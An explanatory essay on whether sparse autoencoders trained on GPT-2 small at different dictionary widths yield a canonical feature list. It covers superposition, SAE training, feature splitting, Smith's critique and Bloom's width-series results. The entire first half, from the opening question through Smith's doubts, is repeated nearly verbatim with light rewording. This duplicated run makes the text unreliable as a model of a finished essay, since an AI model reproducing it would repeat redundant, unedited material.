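# Feature splitting, SAE stitching and meta-SAEs in GPT-2 small: does any dictionary width give a canonical feature list?

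## What would a canonical list of features be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use SAEs to find out which properties of a text a language model represents. The person training an SAE chooses the number of entries in the dictionary, and that choice changes what the entries are. This raises the question of whether some size gives the right list, meaning one that is complete, unique, and made of entries that can't be broken into simpler parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the members of such a list canonical units. They argue, mostly from experiments on the language model GPT-2 small, that SAEs do not find them.

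### GPT-2 small and its neurons

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on millions of web pages to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). GPT-2 small, the smallest version, has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

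The attention and MLP blocks both add their output to the residual stream. At each position, the stream is a vector of 768 numbers, the running sum of everything the model has computed there so far. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after layer i as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. In this section, an activation is one such vector.

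The obvious unit for taking a network apart is the neuron, a single coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer. A GPT-2 of this size has 3,072 of them per layer, according to MosaicML's table. Most neurons do not stand for one thing, though early interpretability researchers hoped they would. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, in this case academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that just 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

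The leading explanation is superposition. A network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Interference between overlapping directions stays small as long as few properties are present at once. Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues worked through a toy case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires on one input, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron even without superposition.

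Work from 2026 has partly restored the case for using neurons as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and could account almost fully for the model's choice of verb form with about 200 MLP neurons, a set as compact as the ones they got from SAEs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that, at a neuron's strongest activations, its triggers were about as coherent as those of an entry in a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP's input-output map. Over its wider range of activations, the neuron was still polysemantic. Neither result gives a ready-made unit for the residual stream, which is what the GPT-2 SAEs decompose. An MLP's hidden layer applies its nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, which favors aligning features with single coordinates. The residual stream is a plain sum,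 so this reason for interpreting coordinates one at a time doesn't apply to its 768 coordinates.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of non-negative numbers f, one for each dictionary entry:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

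Each dictionary entry, with its encoder weights and its decoder weights, is a latent. The column of W_dec that belongs to a latent is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by how active the latent is. Training adjusts all the weights and biases over a large body of text to minimise

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error. The other is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. A higher λ makes fewer latents active and their activations weaker, but it worsens the reconstruction.

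A small example may help. Suppose activations had three coordinates instead of 768, and take x = (1.3, 2.2, 0.7) with a dictionary of three latents. The encoder computes 2, 1 and −0.4, and ReLU turns the last number into 0, so two latents are active. Let their decoder directions be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and let the decoder bias be zero. The reconstruction is

2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)

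The reconstruction differs from x by 0.1 in each of two coordinates, so the squared error is 0.02. The activations sum to 3, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.03 and the total loss is 0.05.

The aim is a small number of active latents, but gradient descent cannot reduce a count directly because it has no useful gradient, so the sum of activations is penalised as a workable substitute. Training could lower this penalty without changing anything else by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder direction at length 1. Later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations (TopK). The pressure towards few active latents also affects what the latents come to represent, which matters a good deal for the question of canonical units.

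The width, or dictionary size, of an SAE is its number of latents. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues range in width from 768 to 98,304. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token (two, in the example). Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between activations and their reconstructions.

Cross-entropy loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The researcher runs the remaining layers on the reconstruction and compares the increase in next-token loss with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is 3 with the real activation, 8 with zeros and 3.5 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 4.5 of the 5 units of added loss, or 90%. The percentage depends on the baseline. For the 768-latent SAE, Leask and colleagues report 91.5% recovered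 when they compare with zeros, and 87.6% when they compare with the average activation.

The remaining quantity is the cosine similarity between two decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two directions in the example have a similarity of 0.48. Because every SAE trained at the same site writes into the same 768-dimensional space, one can use cosine similarity to match latents across dictionaries. One could instead compare when two latents fire, but that takes far more computation. Leask and colleagues compared the two measures on their two narrowest SAEs and found that they agreed well when the cosine similarity was above 0.5 (a coefficient of determination of 0.87).

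None of these numbers measures whether a dictionary is correct. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score that would and tried one based on information theory, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on several checks, including manually reading the latents' top examples.

### Latents, features and atoms

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a latent, which is a concrete component of an SAE, and for the abstract property that the latent may correspond to. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* uses "feature" only for the property. The distinction matters because an SAE produces latents from whatever it is trained on. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. It still produced latents, many of which fired on one particular token, such as "span"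 or "file", while others fired on scattered contexts that nobody could interpret. So the existence of a latent is weak evidence that the trained model computes anything corresponding to it.

A latent is monosemantic when it responds to one coherent concept. Some latents come close to this. In Bricken and colleagues' data, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of their latents fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly.

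A monosemantic latent is not necessarily atomic, because it may still break down into simpler meaningful units. For example, a latent that fires only on red triangles has a single clear meaning, but that meaning has two parts, red and triangle. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary could describe its activations with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active for any given object. Another could use nine, one per combination, with one active at a time. Every latent in both dictionaries is monosemantic, but only the six in the first are atomic. The usual way to interpret a latent is to inspect its top examples, and this check would find nothing wrong with the nine.

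### Three conditions and how they could fail

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is complete, atomic and unique. They offer no procedure for proving that a dictionary meets these conditions, but one can look for evidence that it fails them.

Completeness means that the list contains every feature needed. A dictionary fails this test if adding a latent from another dictionary improves its reconstruction, since the added latent must carry information that was missing. However, better reconstruction does not always mean a better account of what the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active MLP neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction on their output. Models rebuilt this way predicted text more like the originals than transcoder versions did, even though their reconstruction error was much higher. Some of what a dictionary captures may be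 variation that the model never uses. A latent that lowers MSE therefore shows that information was missing, but not whether that information was important.

A latent is not atomic if its decoder direction is approximately the sum of a few other directions that each have their own meaning. The directions must be few and meaningful because any vector in a 768-dimensional space can be decomposed into 768 independent directions.

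Uniqueness fails if an equally good dictionary for the same activations contains different latents. The simplest check is to train another dictionary, from a different random start or at a different width, and compare the decoder directions. The result depends somewhat on how similar the researcher chooses to require two directions to be before counting them as the same latent.

Widening a dictionary can also make one condition easier to meet and another harder. A narrow dictionary may have too few latents to represent every feature, while a very wide SAE could devote one latent to each training data point, which would reconstruct the training data perfectly and explain nothing. Showing that a 768-latent dictionary is incomplete, or that a 98,304-latent one contains compounds, is therefore only weak evidence against a canonical list. The idea would fail if no width in between met all three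 conditions.

### The "true features" conjecture

The hope that such a width exists came from the superposition hypothesis. If a model stores a set of sparse features as directions, then finding them is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed using SAEs to solve this problem and recover the network's own features.

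Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer and found that broad latents split into groups of narrower ones as the dictionary grew. They called this feature splitting, and conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" given unlimited width. In this view, the "true features" form tight clusters with similar directions, and a dictionary too small to represent a whole cluster learns one latent that approximates it. The exact width would then matter less, because a narrow dictionary would be a fair summary of a wide one.

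They had some evidence that the latents were more than an accident of training. When they repeated the analysis on a second transformer with a different random seed, the typical latent closely matched one in the first, with a median activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they called the true-features idea a conjecture and took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features. They also found that latents sometimes merged as well as split from one width to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing the width only shows the same families in more detail.

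### Smith's doubts

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) criticizes the assumptions behind a canonical list. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he questions the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a model represents has its own direction and that each of those directions has a meaning a person can understand in isolation. If the hypothesis were true, a large enough list of features would describe the model completely. Some safety proposals depend on this, because they require researchers to list all of a model's features and check each one for danger.

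One of his objections is that nobody can say what a simple concept is. "Dog" could be simple, it could be a compound of breeds, or "dog" and "greyhound" could both be simple. Without a definition of "simple", atomicity has no fixed meaning and there is no natural point at which to stop splitting a dictionary's features. He also used the coloured shapes to argue that widening a dictionary may just list combinations, giving nine entries for the model's six features.

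His other objections concern things that no catalogue of input properties would include. A program's loop counter has a function but doesn't represent anything in the input, and a language model might have similar internal variables. Some knowledge may also have no explicit representation. When the chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another because of a deep search through possible continuations, the reason may not be stored anywhere inside it.

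These last points seem right to me as cautions about what an SAE could ever show, but we can't test them by comparing dictionaries of different widths.

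## What would a canonical list of features be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, use SAEs to find out which properties of a text a language model represents. The person training an SAE chooses the number of dictionary entries, and that choice changes what the entries are. This raises the question of whether some size gives a list that is complete, unique, and made up of entries that can't be broken into simpler parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the entries in such a list canonical units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they argue, mostly from experiments on the language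 model GPT-2 small, that SAEs do not find them.

### GPT-2 small and its neurons

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on millions of web pages to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-2 small is the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters. It has 12 layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every position separately.

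Both blocks add their output to the residual stream. At each position, the stream is a vector of 768 numbers, the running sum of everything the model has computed there so far. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) writes the stream after layer i as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. Below, an activation is one of these 768-number residual stream vectors.

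The neuron, a single coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer, is the obvious unit for taking a network apart. MosaicML's table for a GPT-2 of this size lists 3,072 neurons per layer. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one kind of thing, although early interpretability researchers hoped that each would stand for just one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

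The leading explanation is superposition. A network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. This works as long as few properties are present at once, which keeps the interference between overlapping directions small. Superposition is probably not the only cause, though. Bricken and colleagues worked through a toy case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires on one input, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires on two inputs, even when there is nothing to superpose.

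Work from 2026 has partly restored the case for neurons as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and could account almost fully for the model's choice of verb form with about 200 MLP neurons, a set about as compact as the ones they got from SAEs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that, at its strongest activations, a neuron was about as coherent as an entry in a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP's input-output map. Over its wider range of activations, the neuron was still polysemantic. Neither result provides a unit for the residual stream, which the GPT-2 SAEs decompose. An MLP's hidden layer applies its nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, which favors aligning features with single coordinates during training. The residual stream is a plain sum, so there is no similar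 reason to interpret its 768 coordinates one at a time.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of non-negative numbers f, one for each dictionary entry:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each dictionary entry, with its encoder weights and its decoder weights, is a latent. The column of W_dec that belongs to a latent is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by how active the latent is. Training adjusts all the weights and biases over a large body of text to minimise

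L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error, and λ‖f‖₁ is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. A higher λ gives fewer and weaker active latents but a worse reconstruction.

A small example may help. Suppose activations had three coordinates instead of 768, and take x = (1.3, 2.2, 0.7) with a dictionary of three latents. The encoder computes 2, 1 and −0.4, and ReLU turns the last number into 0, so two latents are active. Let their decoder directions be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and let the decoder bias be zero. The reconstruction is

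2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)

The reconstruction differs from x by 0.1 in two coordinates, so the squared error is 0.02. The activations sum to 3, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.03 and the total loss is 0.05.

The aim is a small number of active latents, but a count has no useful gradient, so training penalises the sum of activations instead. On its own, this penalty has a flaw. Training could shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder direction to match, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder direction at length 1. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations (TopK). The pressure towards few active latents also affects what the latents come to represent, which matters a good deal for the question of canonical units.

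The width of an SAE, or its dictionary size, is its number of latents. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues range in width from 768 to 98,304. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token (two in the example). Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between activations and their reconstructions.

Cross-entropy loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Researchers compare the resulting increase in loss with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is 3 with the real activation, 8 with zeros and 3.5 with the reconstruction, zeros raise the loss by 5 and the reconstruction avoids 4.5 of that increase, so the SAE has recovered 90%. The score depends on the baseline. For the 768-latent SAE, Leask and colleagues report 91.5% recovered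 relative to zeros and 87.6% relative to the average activation.

Cosine similarity compares two decoder directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles; the two directions in the example have a similarity of 0.48. Every SAE trained at the same site writes into the same 768-dimensional space, so cosine similarity can be used to match latents across dictionaries. Latents can also be matched by comparing when they fire, but that takes more computation. Leask and colleagues compared the two measures on their two narrowest SAEs and found that they agreed well when cosine similarity was above 0.5 (a coefficient of determination of 0.87).

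None of these numbers shows that a dictionary is correct. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score that would show this. They tried one based on information theory, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They then relied on several signals, including judging the latents by eye.

### Latents, features and atoms

Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the components of an SAE and the concepts they may correspond to. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bart, Michael and Patrick call the component a latent and the concept a feature. The distinction matters because an SAE will produce latents from almost any activations. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its latents still fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", while others fired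 on scattered contexts that the team could make little sense of. So the existence of a latent is weak evidence that the trained model computes anything corresponding to it.

A latent is monosemantic when it responds to one coherent concept. Some latents come close. In Bricken and colleagues' data, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly.

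A monosemantic latent can still break down into simpler meaningful units, in which case it is not atomic. For example, a latent that fires only on red triangles has a single clear meaning, but that meaning has two parts, red and triangle. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary could describe its activations with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active for any given object. Another could use nine, one per combination, with one active at a time. Every latent in both dictionaries is monosemantic, but only the six in the first are atomic. The usual way to interpret a latent is to read through its top examples, which would reveal no problem with the nine.

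### Three conditions and how they could fail

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is complete, atomic and unique. They offer no procedure for proving that a dictionary meets these conditions, but one can look for evidence that it fails them.

A list is complete if it contains every necessary feature. It is incomplete if adding a latent from another dictionary improves reconstruction, because that latent must carry information the list lacked. But better reconstruction does not always mean a better account of what the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active MLP neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction on their output. Models rebuilt this way made predictions closer to the originals' than models rebuilt with transcoders did, even though their reconstruction error was much higher. A dictionary may capture some variation that the model never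 uses, so a latent that lowers MSE shows that something was missing, but not that it was important.

A latent is not atomic if its decoder direction is approximately the sum of a few other directions, each with its own meaning. These directions must be few and meaningful because any vector in a 768-dimensional space can be decomposed into 768 independent directions.

Uniqueness fails if an equally good dictionary for the same activations contains different latents. The simplest check is to train another dictionary, from a different random start or at a different width, and compare the decoder directions. The researcher must decide how similar two directions have to be to count as the same latent, and the result depends somewhat on that threshold.

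Widening a dictionary can also help meet one condition while making another harder to meet. A narrow dictionary may have too few latents to cover every feature, while an SAE with one latent for every data point could reconstruct the training data perfectly but would explain nothing. Showing that a 768-latent dictionary is incomplete, or that a 98,304-latent one contains compounds, therefore does little by itself to undermine the idea of a canonical list. Finding that no width meets all three conditions would refute it.

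### The "true features" conjecture

Hope for such a width came from the superposition hypothesis. If a model stores a set of sparse features as directions, then finding them is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed using SAEs to solve this problem and recover the network's own features.

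Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer and found that broad latents were replaced by groups of narrower ones as the dictionary grew, which they called feature splitting. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" given unlimited width. On this view, the "true features" often come in tight families with similar directions, and a dictionary too small to hold a whole family returns less specific features that cover the same family. The exact width would then matter less than one might expect, because a narrow dictionary would be a fair summary of a wide one.

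They had some evidence that the latents were more than an accident of training. When they repeated the exercise on a second transformer with a different random seed, the typical latent had a close match there, with a median activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they offered the true-features idea only as a conjecture, and took no position on whether models fundamentally consist of features. In their own results, latents sometimes merged as well as split from one width to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wider dictionaries simply show the same families in more detail.

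### Smith's doubts

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith challenges the assumptions behind a canonical feature list. Smith works on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis makes the larger claim that everything a model represents has its own direction, and that a person can understand what each direction means in isolation. If this were true, a large enough list of features would completely describe the model. Some safety proposals depend on this, because they would have researchers list all of a model's features and check each one for danger.

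He objects that it is hard to say what a simple concept is. "Dog" could be simple or a compound of breeds, or "dog" and "greyhound" could both be simple. Unless this is settled, atomicity has no fixed meaning and there is no natural point at which a dictionary should stop splitting features. He also used the coloured shapes to argue that widening a dictionary may just enumerate combinations, giving nine entries where the model has six features.

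Other objections concern things that a list of input properties would leave out. A program's loop counter has a definite function but doesn't represent anything in the input, and a language model might have similar internal variables. Some knowledge may have no explicit representation. When the chess program AlphaZero selects one move over another because of a deep search through possible continuations, there may be no single place inside it that represents the reason. These objections are serious for anyone who wants a full account of a model, but comparing dictionaries of different widths cannot test them.

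Smith later took a firmer view, writing that "is wrong" would have made a better title for the essay. He also wrote that the outlook he had criticised, which he now called "SAE realism", had lost much of its influence. He still thought SAEs were useful for exploration.

One part of the dispute can be tested experimentally. In a comment on the essay, Smith pointed out that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that a wide enough, well-tuned SAE should converge on a set of ground-truth features, perhaps with a visible jump in the scaling curves when it does. As far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models.

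## What changes when the same layer gets a wider dictionary?

Testing for the convergence that Smith described requires SAEs that differ in width and as little else as possible. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the paper by Leask and colleagues, trained eight such SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2 small. The narrowest has 768 latents, and each of the others is twice as wide as the one before, up to 98,304. Most of the experiments on canonical units compare these SAEs.

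### How Bloom trained the series

All eight SAEs decompose the residual stream as it enters layer 8. Layer numbering starts at 0, so eight of the model's twelve layers have already written to the stream by then. The SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, in sequences of at most 128 tokens. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once, so these dictionaries could not learn features that depend on text several hundred tokens back.

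Bloom published the training logs as *Jbloom's workspace*. They list the same settings for every run, including the learning rate (4 × 10⁻⁴), the batch size (4,096 tokens), the L1 coefficient λ (8 × 10⁻⁵) and the random seed. Training took about two hours for the narrowest dictionary and about seven for the widest.

The model card for *Feature Splitting SAEs*, the width series jbloom put on Hugging Face, describes the method as identical to that of Bloom's earlier release, *GPT2 Small SAEs*. That release has one SAE of 24,576 latents for each of the model's 12 layers, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls it the de facto reference for GPT-2 small. The 24,576-latent SAE in the width series is therefore closely related to a dictionary that many other researchers have used.

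The weights are in the Hugging Face repository GPT2-Small-Feature-Splitting-Experiment-Layer-8, and the open-source library SAELens can load them. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosts the dashboards under the title *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*. Each dashboard shows the passages where a latent fires most strongly and the next tokens it makes more or less likely.

Two features of this design limit these comparisons. Each width has only one training run, so small differences between SAEs of neighbouring widths may be noise. Every SAE was also trained on the same 300 million tokens, regardless of width. With 35 latents active per token, the average latent in the 768-wide SAE fired about 14 million times during training. In the widest SAE, with 44 active per token, the average was about 134,000, roughly a hundredth as many. Some of the rarer latents in that SAE will have had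 far fewer examples than that to learn from.

A dictionary is effectively narrower than its nominal width if many of its latents are dead, meaning that they never fire. Bloom used ghost gradients, which add a term to the loss so that dead latents still receive a training signal. He counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 5,000 training steps, or about 20 million tokens. The final ghost-gradient loss in his logs is exactly zero at every width, as expected if no latent had been silent for that long.

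This is reassuring but not conclusive, because it is a single-step reading, not a count of latents. The technique also had a bug in the earlier release. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that the code applied a ReLU before an exponential instead of the exponential alone, and that ghost gradients did not work as intended, although the SAEs were still quite good. In a later study of the width series, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom mention "very sparse and potentially dead latents" in the larger dictionaries. The effective width of the largest SAEs may therefore be somewhat below their nominal width.

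### Reconstruction gets better, by less each time

The results for all eight SAEs come from Leask and colleagues. The fourth column is the difference between each MSE and the one above it.

| Width | L0 | MSE | Fall in MSE from the previous width | Loss recovered, relative to zeros | Loss recovered, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.50 | 94.2% | 91.5% |
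| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.33 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.17 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times wider reduces MSE by 58%, but the gains shrink. The first doubling lowers MSE by 0.50, or 18% of the remaining error, and the last lowers it by 0.07, or between 5% and 6%.

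The error declines more and more slowly as the dictionary widens, without the jump that Smith thought a true list of features might produce. The small final gain could mean that the dictionary is nearly complete, but it could equally mean that the widest SAE's latents got too little training. Training a series of SAEs in which the wider ones get more text would help to separate these explanations.

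The loss-recovered columns also level off as the dictionary widens. The percentages measured against zeroing the activation look high partly because zeroing is so destructive. In Bloom's logs, it gives a next-token loss of 11.28, which is worse than the loss from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens (ln 50,257, or about 10.8). Replacing the activation with its average is a fairer baseline. By that measure, the narrowest SAE fails to recover 12.4% of the loss and the widest fails to recover 3.0%.

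L0, by contrast, climbs from 35.2 to 43.8 over the first three doublings, then stays between 42.4 and 43.9. Because the number of latents keeps doubling, the fraction active on a typical token drops from 4.6% to 0.045%, which is about 44 of the more than 98,000 latents in the widest SAE.

### Width was not the only thing that changed

Bloom used the same L1 coefficient at every width, which fixes the penalty per unit of activation but not the sparsity. The balance between reconstruction error and total activation still shifts with width. The 6,144-latent SAE has a lower error than the 768-latent one, but it also uses about nine more latents per token. Some of the early improvement in the table may therefore come from the extra active latents rather than the wider dictionary.

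Another researcher, commenting on Bussmann and Leask's 2024 post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which first presented the comparison, noted that it is easy to misjudge whether an SAE with a better MSE but a worse L0 is an improvement. The researcher recommended always considering the two together, as a frontier of possible trade-offs. Plotting that frontier takes several SAEs at each width, trained with different penalties, but Bloom's series has only one SAE per width.

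The upper part of the series is easier to interpret because L0 barely changes from 6,144 latents onwards. MSE falls from 1.63 to 1.14 over that range, and an increase in the number of active latents can't explain the drop.

The logs show where the improvement in the training objective came from, although they measure error on a different scale from the table. At a width of 768, the final logged loss consists of 0.0250 for error and 0.0126 for the penalty. At 98,304, the figures are 0.0094 and 0.0117, so nearly all of the gain over the whole series comes from better reconstruction. Between 6,144 and 98,304, though, about a fifth of the gain comes from the penalty, because the summed activation drops from 162 to 146 with L0 almost unchanged. This means that active latents in the wide dictionaries are weaker on average. These figures come from the last logged batch of each run, so the exact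 shares are unreliable, but they suggest that the extra latents in a wide SAE help reduce both parts of the loss.

Google DeepMind later built a similar series of SAEs of increasing width for the larger model Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000 and matching sparsity coefficients, and compares the widths along whole curves of fidelity against sparsity. All else equal, wider SAEs reconstructed better at a given level of sparsity, so the benefit of width does not seem to be just a side effect of allowing more latents to fire.

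It is harder to say how much sparsity affects which latents an SAE learns. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. Those SAEs used a TopK design, which sets the number of active latents directly. Latents that recurred almost unchanged across sizes were much more common when that number was low. The result comes from embeddings rather than GPT-2's residual stream, but it is a reason not to attribute every difference between two of Bloom's dictionaries to width.

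### Feature splitting, from the base64 latents onwards

None of these measures shows what the additional latents represent. The best-known pattern is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues studied in most detail for base64. Base64 encodes arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and a typical string looks random.

The 512-latent SAE had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token in base64 strings. In the 4,096-latent SAE, three latents together covered roughly the same tokens. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. This difference makes sense for a model that predicts the next token. Consecutive digits usually form a single token, so a digit token suggests that the next token is not made of digits. The digit latent accordingly gave less weight to digits as the next token.

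The third latent followed no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it fired strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then decoded the passages on which each latent fired most strongly, and only the third latent's passages contained readable text. It was firing on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had even more base64 latents.

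This is close to the best case for splitting. The narrow latents pick out distinctions that a person had not thought to look for, and at least one of them matters for prediction. The same was true of a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing. The broad version raised the probability of generic nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower version from the widest of the three SAEs fired in machine learning text and raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", while another fired in texts on gravitation and field theory and raised the probability of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

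But splitting is also a drawback for anyone who wants a complete list. *Gemma Scope* treats it as a sign that wide SAEs do not always use their extra capacity to cover a broader range of features. A latent used to distinguish "the" in one branch of physics from "the" in another is not available for a concept that the dictionary lacks altogether.

### Parents, children and families

Studying splitting across a whole dictionary requires a rule for which latents in the wider SAE descend from which latents in the narrower one. For the GPT-2 series, Bussmann and Leask called two such latents child and parent if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was above 0.7. A latent can have several parents or several children.

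"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes the threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. It lies near the point where adding a wide latent to the narrow SAE starts to do more harm than good, and also near 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees. Squaring the similarity gives the share of the child's squared length that lies along the parent's direction, which is 49% at a similarity of 0.7. Just over half of what a child adds to the reconstruction, measured by squared length, can therefore lie outside the parent's direction.

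Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 879 have at least one parent in the 768-wide SAE and 657 have none. Many of the 879 did not come from splitting. For example, one has a similarity of 0.99 with a latent in the 768-wide SAE, and both fire strongly on the word "with", so the wider SAE has just learned the same latent again. There are only 879 children for 768 possible parents, so parents can't have many children on average at this first doubling unless many of the 768 have none. Widespread splitting would need more doublings to appear.

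Leask and colleagues turn the links into a graph, with the narrow latents on one side and the wide ones on the other. Each connected piece of the graph is a family. If narrow latent A has children 1 and 2, and narrow latent B has children 2 and 3, then child 2 connects A to B and all five latents belong to one family, even though A may have little in common with child 3. When Leask and colleagues swap latents between dictionaries, they swap whole families.

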